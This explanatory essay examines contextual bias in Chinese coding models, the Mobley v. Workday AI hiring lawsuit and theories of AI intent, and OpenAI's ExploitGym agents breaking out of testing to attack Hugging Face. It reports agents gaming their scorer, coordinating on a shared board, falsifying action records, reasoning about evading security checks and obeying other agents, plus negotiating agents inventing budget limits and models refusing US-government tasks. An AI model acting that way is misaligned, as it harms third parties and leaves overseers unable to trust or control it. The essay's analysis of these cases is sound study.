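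Two results suggest that such traits sometimes pass from one model to another and sometimes don't. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Llama, a Western model, on R1's responses. This model often showed even more extreme biases than R1. If the original Llama doesn't show these biases, they must have come from R1's responses. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a model that the AI company CTGT trained on the outputs of a later DeepSeek model, V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but CTGT's model answered that there was. Semafor's report covers answers to political questions, so it doesn't show whether a bias in code would disappear as easily.

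### Tests of later models

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American defence contractor, published the closest thing to a replication, *What's in America's Code?* (2026). Its researchers tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, three other Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026. They used nearly the same system prompt as CrowdStrike and included neutral customers such as a local restaurant and a hobby photographer.

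Their main result concerns a different customer, however. They asked each model to build an administrator's console, either for nobody in particular or for a US government agency. The table shows how much the vulnerability score of the code changed for the agency, and how often each model refused other tasks for the US government that touched on subjects sensitive in China:

| Model | Change in vulnerability score | Refusal rate |
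|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

DeepSeek's newer model therefore showed only a small change. The researchers' prompts also included a bank in Tibet, a Uyghur human rights group and a Falun Gong organisation, but the technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* gives no figures for the quality of the code written for them. No one has yet published a replication of CrowdStrike's central finding.

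The table is weak evidence against the idea that more political training simply means worse code. Kimi refused about a third of the sensitive tasks, but its code for the agency was no worse than usual. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports that Kimi had the lowest overall vulnerability score of all five models. MiniMax refused more often than Qwen, but its code changed much less. Because there are only four Chinese models, and refusals and code were measured on different tasks, the table can't rule out that political training worsened some models' code as a side effect.

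To check that the refusals were political, Booz Allen wrote many of the tasks in two versions, one about China and one about Russia, such as building a tool to detect Chinese or Russian hackers. According to the appendix, the models refused the Chinese version and accepted the Russian one in all cases. This can't be literally true if DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only 8% of the tasks, but a consistent difference between the two versions would still be good evidence of trained censorship. The same method would work for testing whether code quality differs.

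The models' reasoning is some evidence for both a side effect and confusion. In a webinar on the page for Booz Allen's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code for U.S. applications*, one of the researchers said that some models wrote 70 to 150 lines of reasoning about what Chinese policy allowed before writing ordinary code for a US agency, and that the code was worse as a result. In one test in the appendix, MiniMax recalled a rule against military work but still wrote the code, with six references to software packages that didn't exist. If this happens often, political training may weaken code by distracting the model. But when the host asked about the root cause, the researcher's colleague said it was hard to say.

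Booz Allen found no backdoors and says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional, but it recommends banning the Chinese models from government work. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that the evidence was not enough to support the causal claims and that prompts that state a government employer are unnatural. Heim found the study credible. He attributed the effect to training that follows the party line and guessed that it was "probably not that large in practice". He added that a copyright notice in the existing code can identify the customer to a coding agent even if the prompt doesn't.

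In October 2026 the AI security company Hirundo reported a similar test of Qwen3-Coder. According to *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), 70% of the applications that the model wrote for an American defence contractor had vulnerabilities, compared with 59% for a Chinese one. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US Contractor* (Arghire, 2026) reports the same 11-point gap as a relative increase of 19%. Without figures for a neutral customer, we can't tell whether the model writes worse code for American companies or better code for Chinese ones.

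The gap disappeared after a change to the model's parameters, which suggests that developers can remove such a bias once they know about it. This doesn't show where the bias came from, because the same kind of change could remove a planted trigger, a side effect of political training or a learned association, all of which would be stored in the parameters.

DeepSeek doesn't seem to have responded to any of these findings. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reported in September 2025 that the company had not responded to the Washington Post, and it also didn't reply to Fox News about the Booz Allen study. Its silence is not evidence of sabotage. DeepSeek could settle part of the question by describing R1's political training or by running CrowdStrike's prompts on versions of R1 from before and after that training.

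### Whether the weaker code is spite

We would need evidence that R1 wants Tibetans or Uyghurs to come to harm before we could call its weaker code spite toward them. A higher rate of flaws isn't enough, because a biased or distracted model would also produce more flaws.

The guaranteed-outcome test, which checks whether a system acts the same way when the outcome is already certain, could help show whether the model adds flaws in order to expose users' data. The system prompt could say that the Tibetan customer will publish all its users' data tomorrow, whatever the code does. If the model adds flaws to expose those users, it now has no reason to, so its code should become as secure as its code for a neutral customer. If the flaws come from confusion or a side effect of training, the code should remain less secure.

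The announcement might also lead R1 to write less secure code because security matters less for data that will soon be public. The experimenter would therefore have to make the same announcement about a neutral customer and see whether the gap between the two customers closes. This would require far more data than CrowdStrike collected for each combination. With 250 responses in each of the four conditions, the standard error of the change in the gap would be more than 5 points, larger than the 4.4 points that Tibet may have added. With 3,000 responses in each, it would be about 1.5 points.

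Even if the gap closed, the motive might not be spite. The experts in the Washington Post's report suggested that R1 might infer, without instructions, that it should write flawed code for a region it has learned to regard as rebellious. It would then intend the harm, but possibly in order to do what it thinks its developers or the Chinese government want. An experimenter could also tell R1 that the authorities in Beijing had approved the project and wanted it to be secure. That would lead R1 to write better code if it was trying to comply, but would give it no reason to if it wanted Tibetans to suffer.

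Nobody has published either experiment, and the available evidence fits spite poorly. If the Washington Post's figure comes from the same data, mentioning Tibet added about four or five flawed programs per hundred for control systems. R1 also wrote its worst code for the Islamic State, and some of its code for Tibet was too broken to run. "Contextual bias" describes the weaker code better than "spite" does, whichever explanation turns out to be right. The absence of spite would not make a Tibetan company's insecure payment system any safer, and in some areas of law, unequal results can count as discrimination even when unintended.

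## Hiring software and discrimination without intent

An employer can break US employment law by deliberately treating people differently, but also by using a hiring practice that shuts out one group more than another without good reason, even if nobody intended that result. Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, whose software helps employers screen job applicants, tests how these rules apply when software is part of the selection process.

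Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. By his account, he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and he has been rejected every time. One application was for a position at Hewlett Packard much like the one he already held there as a contractor. Another time, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

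Mobley sued Workday in 2023, accusing it of intentionally discriminating by race and age, and of using tools that disproportionately rejected Black, older and disabled applicants. Workday denies this. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson says that customers keep full control of hiring and that the technology considers only job qualifications, not protected traits such as race or age.

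### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In law, disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected trait. It doesn't require ill will. In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled against Johnson Controls, a battery maker that had barred fertile women from jobs involving lead. The company said it wanted to protect their future children, but it had still excluded them because of their sex. A designed bias can therefore be intentional discrimination without any spite.

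Disparate impact is the unequal effect of a practice that looks neutral. The idea comes from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had long kept its Black employees in the labour department, where the pay was lowest. It required a high-school diploma for jobs in other departments, and on the day the Civil Rights Act's ban on employment discrimination took effect, it added two aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

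The lower courts found that Duke Power had not adopted these requirements in order to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled for the Black employees anyway, because the company hadn't shown that a diploma or a test score was related to doing the jobs well. White employees it had hired before the requirements existed were performing satisfactorily without them.

Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. An applicant must identify a specific practice and show that it causes a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for its business. Even if that defence succeeds, the applicant can win by pointing to an equally useful alternative that causes less disparity, if the employer refuses to adopt it. Employers have an easier defence in age cases, where they need only show that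 they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

Intent still affects what an applicant who wins can receive. Under Title VII, victims of intentional discrimination can claim compensation for distress and, from private employers, punitive damages. Victims of disparate impact can generally get only lost pay and a court order to change the practice.

### The July 2024 ruling

Workday asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that it sells software and doesn't employ the people its customers hire. Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The federal laws define "employer" to include any agent of an employer. An agent in this legal sense is a person or company that acts for another, so the agent was Workday, not its software.

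Lin reasoned that a company becomes an employer's agent when the employer hands it a traditional function such as hiring. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers did this by letting its tools reject some applicants and recommend others. If an employer instead sorted applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removed everyone over 40, the spreadsheet software's maker would not be an agent, because its product would play no part in deciding whom to hire. Lin also saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading CVs in an office, since that would let employers avoid liability by delegating discrimination to a program.

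Lin let the disparate impact claims on race, age and disability proceed, but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about its tools' discriminatory effects, but Lin wrote that under the appeal court's precedents, awareness of a harmful effect isn't enough to establish intent. Mobley may ask to restore the intentional claims if evidence exchanged before trial, in discovery, shows that Workday meant to discriminate.

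At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they could support a case, so the ruling does not establish that the software is biased. Mobley's own rejections are weak evidence of a disparity between groups, because a younger white applicant with the same CV might also have been rejected 100 times. Lin found them sufficient at this stage when combined with his allegation that Workday had trained its tools on biased data. To prove the claim, Mobley would need results for many other applicants.

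### From one applicant to thousands

On 16 May 2025, Lin provisionally certified a collective, a group of people suing together, for the age claim. Other older applicants could then learn about the case and join it, and more than 15,000 joined. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss most of an expanded complaint. According to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026), one surviving claim is that the software uses indicators, such as gaps in employment, that can put disabled people at a disadvantage.

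In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify much larger classes, covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked her to dissolve the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings. The case concerns three features. One compares a CV with a job posting, another rates how well an application fits, and the third finds past applicants for new openings. Workday says that two companies built them, that they learned from different data, and that each customer decides whether and how to use them. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

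Lin plans to hear arguments on the classes in March 2027. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reported on 12 November that she had not yet ruled on the age collective. No court has decided whether the tools discriminate.

### The four-fifths rule

US agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as a rough test for disparate impact. It compares each group's pass rate with that of the group that does best, and a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of a disparate impact. Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants in one group pass a screening and 40 of 100 in another do. The ratio is

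0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67

which is below 0.8. In the census figures from *Griggs*, the ratio for high-school diplomas was 12/34, or about 0.35.

The ratio does not reflect the number of applicants. If 6 of 10 people pass in one group and 4 of 10 in the other, the ratio is still 0.67, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time, even if everyone had a 50% chance of passing. If 60 of 100 passed in one group and 40 of 100 in the other, chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. The difference between groups can also be serious when the ratio is above 0.8. If 98 of 100 pass in one group and 90 of 100 in another, the ratio is 0.92, although people in the second group fail five times as often. The agencies' guidelines allow for both problems by including sample size and statistical significance in the assessment.

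A low ratio also leaves the cause open. Imagine a tool that passes 70% of applicants for an office job and 20% for an engineering job, whatever group they belong to:

| Job | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 56 of 80 pass | 28 of 40 pass |
| Engineering | 4 of 20 pass | 12 of 60 pass |
| Total | 60 of 100 pass | 40 of 100 pass |

The groups do equally well in each job, but the overall ratio is 0.67 because more of the second group applied for the job that is harder to get. This is one reason it matters whether Mobley and the other plaintiffs can treat thousands of job openings at hundreds of employers as a single practice. A fair analysis would compare people who applied for the same or similar jobs.

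Deliberate discrimination could produce the same totals. If 60 people in each group would have passed, but someone set the tool to reject 20 of the 60 in the second group, only 40 would pass. An investigator can use the four-fifths rule to identify tools that need a closer look, but needs other evidence to show intent.

### The 2025 change in federal policy

In April 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws on job discrimination, filed a brief arguing that Workday could be liable (Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024). A year later, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact.

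On *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, the lawyer Jerry Maatman describes the order as "outlawing" the theory, at least for the EEOC. But a president can't repeal a statute by executive order, and applicants can still bring disparate impact claims themselves, as Mobley has done. According to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, experts think there have been few such lawsuits partly because applicants often don't realise that an employer used AI to screen them.

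### Where intent can enter a biased system

An instruction to discriminate is the clearest case. At a hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that sells employers a tool that secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The lawyer accepted that the employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew about the screening. Lin concluded that nobody seemed to be liable for it unless the law also covered the vendor as the employers' agent. Only the vendor intends to discriminate, even though the employers are the ones who turn people away.

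An employer can also discriminate intentionally through its choice of target, which is what developers train the software to predict. Suppose an employer wants a tool that predicts who will accept a low salary, and older applicants get worse scores because they have usually earned more. If the employer only wants to save money, this isn't disparate treatment by age, because the Supreme Court has held that the motive must be age itself and not some other feature. It would be disparate treatment if the employer chose the target to keep older people out. The software would be identical in both cases, just as a grim trigger program makes the same moves whatever its author hoped to achieve. To tell the cases apart, an investigator would need emails, records of meetings or evidence about which other targets the employer considered.

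If recruiters once deliberately rejected Black applicants, a model trained to imitate their decisions may also reject them without its developers knowing. Removing race and age from the data may not help. Mobley's CV showed that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black college for men, so a model could infer his race, sex and approximate age. Developers don't automatically share the recruiters' intent, but those who chose the data in order to reproduce its pattern would have an intent of their own.

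The hardest case is a company that knows about an effect and leaves it in place. Suppose a vendor tests its tool, finds a ratio of 0.67 and keeps selling it. In a 1979 case about hiring preferences for military veterans, the Supreme Court said that discriminatory purpose means acting at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A vendor that would remove the gap if it could do so without giving anything up is acting in spite of it. The Court's distinction is close to the philosophical definition of intention, which also excludes side effects that an agent merely foresees.

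One way to test whether the gap is only a side effect is to offer the vendor a version that predicts job performance just as well without it. If switching costs nothing and the vendor refuses, it is harder to believe that the gap is only a side effect. An employer's refusal could also count against it in a disparate impact case, because the law requires employers to take equally good alternatives seriously.

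### Risky agents without intentions

All of these intentions belong to people. When an AI agent chooses a harmful action, there may be no human intention behind it, and a law that requires one might not apply. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, want the law to cover such cases without attributing a mind to the software. They argue that current AI agents don't have intentions as humans do, and that the people and companies that design, deploy and use them are always responsible.

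Ayres and Balkin borrow two methods that courts already use. The first is to ascribe an intention regardless of what anyone wanted. In some injury cases, for example, the law treats people who know that harm is substantially certain as if they had desired it. Under the proposal, courts would similarly presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The second is to compare conduct with an objective standard, such as the care a reasonable person would take. Where a law makes humans liable only if they acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, Ayres and Balkin would instead ask whether the people behind an AI program designed, maintained and used it reasonably.

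Their main example is defamation. If someone asks a language model to list a person's crimes and it invents some, it makes no sense to ask whether the model knew the accusations were false, so Ayres and Balkin would ask whether its developers took reasonable steps, such as testing and filtering, to reduce the risk. They would also expect a user to check the output before publishing it. By the same reasoning, a court considering the attack on Scott Shambaugh could ask whether a reasonable operator would have let an agent publish posts about named people without reading them first. It wouldn't need to decide whether the agent felt malice.

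Ayres and Balkin defend the lower standard by arguing that the law requires proof of a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect liberty. People might avoid legitimate speech if an honest mistake could make them liable, but an AI program has no liberty to protect, and fear of liability won't silence it. However, the lower standard could still deter the people who would pay the damages. A small developer might withdraw a useful tool because it can't predict what a court will consider reasonable. This is a drawback of their proposal, though the makers of other products already face the same problem.

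A standard of reasonableness also blurs the legal distinction between intentional and unintentional discrimination. A vendor that secretly excludes graduates of Black colleges and a vendor that forgets to test its tool have both behaved unreasonably, but the first has done something worse. Courts could keep the distinction by using the reasonableness standard to decide who must compensate the victims, and requiring evidence of human intent before punishing a vendor further.

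### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to call an AI agent's conduct intentional. They argue that intent in law has never depended only on what happens in someone's mind. A person who signs a contract to sell a farm and later claims it was a joke may have to sell, because the law relies on how the conduct looked to the buyer. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing to them what their employees knew and intended.

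They would therefore ask whether treating an AI agent's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of a particular law. They list five considerations: how independently the system acts, whether it persists towards a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. Responsibility then falls on the principal, the person or company for whom the system acts. A company that gives an agent a broad mandate, such as negotiating the best available terms, takes on the risk of how the agent uses that freedom. The same conduct could count as intentional in a claim for compensation but not in a criminal prosecution.

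Gervais and Nay support this with two experiments. In 50 trials, an agent had to build a server while the researchers introduced faults such as missing files. The agent often changed its method but never changed its goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over software, agents made up budget limits to get a better price, without being told to. The negotiations are good evidence that a company can't foresee every tactic its agent will use. The server trials are less informative, because a system that simply follows its instructions would also stick to its goal.

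They cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that AI systems can't have intentions because they lack minds. The criticism is mostly unfair, since Ayres and Balkin also want courts to ascribe intentions to programs for legal purposes. The same company would often have to pay under either approach.

The five considerations have a more serious weakness in hiring cases. An opaque screening tool would score highly on opacity and risk even if its bias were an accident. Opacity may be a good reason to demand less proof from a victim who can't inspect the tool, but it isn't evidence that anyone, or anything, rejected applicants because of their age. A court that treated it as evidence of that would turn disparate impact into disparate treatment. Gervais and Nay reply in general terms that the considerations justify a legal attribution and don't establish a mental fact,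 but a company could still have to pay punitive damages for a purpose that nobody had.

Another objection is that attributing intent to a system amounts to making it a legal person. Gervais and Nay answer this well, noting that the system would gain no rights and owe no damages, and that a finding of intent for one purpose would not carry over to others.

Their approach needs a principal whom a court can identify. The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human responsible for them. For instance, the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh is still anonymous. In other cases, more than one party could be responsible. Workday says that its customers make the hiring decisions, and a customer could reply that it relied on Workday's scores. Gervais and Nay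 would divide responsibility according to what each party controlled, but they don't give a formula for this.

### Harms that no person foresaw

Neither theory easily covers harm that nobody could reasonably have predicted. Ayres and Balkin's presumption covers only foreseeable consequences, and reasonable care doesn't require protection against a risk that no reasonable person would have noticed. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. Many people could have predicted that an unsupervised agent with a blog might defame someone, even if few would have predicted that a coding agent would research and attack a volunteer over a rejected contribution.

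Gervais and Nay argue that people can be reckless without foreseeing the exact harm, if they knowingly release a system that poses a serious and unjustified risk. Each documented incident makes it harder for the next developer to claim ignorance, but this doesn't help the victims of the first incident of a given kind. For cases where fault is too hard to prove, Gervais and Nay suggest requiring insurance, setting up shared compensation funds or making companies pay for harm regardless of fault.

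*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law themselves, which could prevent some harms that their developers never considered. Such a hiring agent would refuse an instruction to reject older applicants. It would be less reliable at avoiding disparate impact, because it would need results for whole groups of applicants, and one employer's agent may see only a few applicants.

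Disparate impact law already covers unforeseen harm in the areas it governs. Mobley has to prove that a specific practice caused a disparity, but not that Workday wanted, expected or could have predicted it. Workday would then have to justify the practice. This approach would be harder to apply to a single act, such as the attack on Shambaugh, because there is no group of similar decisions to compare.

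## The Hugging Face intrusion and the words used to describe it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI systems can attack software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face.

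The agents had no apparent quarrel with Hugging Face, so spite isn't the obvious explanation. The case is still useful for studying motives because investigators could read what the agents wrote while they acted and compare it with what other people said the agents wanted.

### Answers or the scorer

At first the agents seemed to have been trying to pass their test, ExploitGym. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for the answers. OpenAI had said they acted without malicious intent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

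Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged instead that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that would mark their work. Their outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, was published on 26 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

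Each agent had to attack a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be attacked this way, which they hadn't intended. Within hours of making contact, agents with impossible tasks had found another way to produce the correct strings. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each string. They hoped records of earlier test runs on Hugging Face would show them how to fool it.

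They were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the string it already had.

### The evidence for a motive

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files. To check for gaps, they took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the agent for 99 of the messages.

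They then used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to label the motives that 100 agents expressed when they joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive expressed on joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
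| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents expressed both of the first two motives, since 97 + 89 − 100 = 86. The early account was therefore more incomplete than wrong. When Sol had to pick one primary motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. With 100 agents, the standard error of that gap is about 9 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

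Sol's labels are a bigger source of doubt. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check them in detail, and they say the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want the record of an earlier run for several reasons. Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, supplying about 5% of the agents. When it analysed transcripts, it often adopted the agent's point of view.

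The agents' situation supports the finding even without these labels. They already had the strings, and many had concluded that no legitimate solution existed, so they still needed information about the scorer.

None of the seven motives is a wish to harm Hugging Face. One agent had credentials that let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to on ethical grounds, although it kept using the credentials in other ways. A spiteful agent would have had a reason to do the damage. This is only modest evidence against spite, since the agent might also have lost its access if it broke the machines.

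### Reasoning and messages as evidence

The agents' reasoning is better evidence of their motives than their messages are, because they write messages to influence other agents. One agent pressed another to go through with a risky experiment by telling it that the result would save hundreds of others. That message shows what the sender expected to be persuasive, which may differ from what it wanted.

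The agents don't seem to have written their reasoning for an audience. Many tried to falsify the record of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that they tried to manipulate their reasoning. The reasoning also contained admissions that an agent concerned with appearances would have left out, such as that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server. OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their written reasoning, which probably reduces the pressure on them to make it look good.

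Written reasoning can still leave out what produced an action. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which models often changed their answers after receiving a hint but mentioned relying on it in only 20–30% of cases.

The writer Venkatesh Rao suggests that an agent's words may help cause its behaviour even when they explain that behaviour falsely. His example is Cutie, a robot in Isaac Asimov's fiction that keeps an energy beam steady because it believes a "Master" demands it. The belief is false, but the robot's behaviour depends on it. An agent that writes about its duty to "the collective" might likewise act differently because of those words, even if the real explanation is how training made it respond to them.

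METR's judgement would be less plausible if agents who had never heard of the supposed check joined the attack just as readily, or if agents gave up as soon as they found solutions. The most direct evidence would come from the guaranteed-outcome test, in which an experimenter tells the agents that any correct string will pass. Agents that wanted to fool the scorer for their own benefit would then submit their strings and leave Hugging Face alone, while agents that were curious about its systems might continue the attack.

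The investigators couldn't run this test on the model responsible for about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated it. There is only a hint from July, when one agent that directed many of the others seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face after finding no connection to the test's target programs. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

### Civilisations, burglars and accidents

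The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra about the investigation, also retold the events as the rise and fall of three agent "civilizations". According to Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI*, his version included "brave comrades", "kamikaze watchers" and an AI that was "delighted" by its "underground brotherhood". Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) suggests that the story was compelling because people could understand it, as the agents wrote to one another in English.

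Some of this vocabulary came from the agents. They called themselves a collective, described some of their actions as altruistic and asked one another to accept "permadeath". They also developed mailboxes, rules for vetoing a plan and signatures to prevent impersonation. The word "civilisation" reflects that inventiveness but suggests a society with many purposes, whereas these agents had been in contact for less than a week and did most of their joint work to cheat on one test.

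Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped Patel with his research, told Axios that the agents were like a whole class breaking into the teacher's office to rewrite their answers. This comparison fits the evidence better because it includes both the purpose and the knowledge that the act was forbidden. It may still suggest that the agents feared being caught by people, and they showed little sign of that.

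Gentler language can mislead too. The phrase "accidental attack" in Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* is accurate about the company, which didn't intend its models to attack anyone, but it doesn't describe the agents, which worked towards the attack for days. Fortune said in a heading in its July article that the AI didn't know it was hacking. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and that at least one refused to take part for that reason.

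Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, writes that the agents showed a kind of selflessness that makes them a frightening opponent, but many of the agents that seemed selfless gave up little. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the result. This looks like the opposite of spite, a negative β in the formula that weighs other players' payoffs. However, many of these agents believed that the scorer would fail them anyway, and one reasoned that its own utility might already be "near zero".

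The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment cancelled its own when its turn came, after estimating that the risk to its task was greater than the benefit. Many agents shared their findings with no clear benefit to themselves, which is better evidence of altruism, though a habit learned in training would also explain it.

### One sentence rewritten in layers

Vivek Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, would prefer the dry style of a report on a plane crash. A writer can get closer to this by taking an ordinary news sentence and adding what it leaves out. In Axios' summary, 1,200 agents from OpenAI "broke out of a test environment, built a secret message board" and then hacked Hugging Face. The table rewrites this in five layers:

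| Layer | Rewritten account |
|---|---|
| What was done | One running copy of a model set up the main message board. About 1,200 copies used it, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. |
| Instructions | OpenAI had told each copy to attack a test program through one specified weakness and nothing else. On the board, copies gave one another further assignments. |
| Training | About 95% of the copies came from an internal research model and 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. |
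| Tools | The copies could run commands and install software from a repository that they all shared. Some could keep working for days. |
| Decisions | OpenAI chose to run the test at this scale with reduced safeguards. About 700 of the copies on the board chose to join the attack, and at least one refused. |

The first layer corrects the number of attackers, because about 500 of the 1,200 agents didn't attack Hugging Face. It also separates three meanings of "the AI": a model, one running copy of it, and a group of copies. Sol's labels describe the motives of individual copies. They don't show that the group had a motive of its own, or that the model has the same motive in other situations.

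How common the behaviour looks also depends on which agents are counted. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them used the board. About 58% of those that did joined the attack, but the share was over 90% among the 533 agents already active there when the attack began.

A description that includes the instructions makes clear that OpenAI gave the agents the goal of passing the test, and that they broke OpenAI's rules in pursuing it. An agent may also have treated assignments from other agents as legitimate instructions. Sol labelled a quarter of the agents as having joined partly because of an assignment or a division of labour.

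The evidence about training is the least complete. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI found that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. The point about collaboration comes from one researcher's remark to Wijk and colleagues, whose agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct.

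The tools help explain the "message board." The copies shared a repository, so each could see traces of the others' activity before any of them tried to communicate.

An account of the intrusion should also cover the decisions people made at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In early July, OpenAI paused some tests to investigate an outage the agents had caused, and on 7 July it approved a restart. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models were operating under reduced safeguards. In its technical report, OpenAI claims the guardrails it uses for its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe.

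Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding human detection. The word "secret" could therefore be misread as meaning that the agents were hiding from people.

Even with all five layers, the account doesn't explain why 700 copies joined. It would have to add something like "because most of them expected to learn how the scorer worked", and "expected" describes a mental state. Including the layers can keep a motive from obscuring the other causes, but the account still needs the motive.

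### What ape-language research got wrong

In July 2025, a year before the intrusion, Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued against careless mental language in research on "scheming", where an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers don't want. They compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

The most famous result of those attempts was an anecdote about a chimpanzee called Washoe, who saw a swan and signed "water bird". Her trainers took this for an invented compound, but nobody had counted how often apes produced combinations that meant nothing. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim, who often strung signs together until he got what he wanted, in one case using 16 signs to beg for an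 orange.

Summerfield and colleagues find four similar weaknesses in research on scheming:

- Researchers rely on anecdotes. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a visual puzzle for it. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.
- Many studies lack proper controls. In one, models gave wrong answers after researchers had told them to underperform, which may show only that models follow instructions.
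- The theory is weak. If a model has one instruction to finish its task and another to shut down, it may waver between them, and researchers may call this resisting shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model might waver in the same way between two desserts.
- Researchers exaggerate in describing their results. One paper uses forms of the word "pretending" 137 times, although a model that can enact many characters may have no single identity to pretend from.

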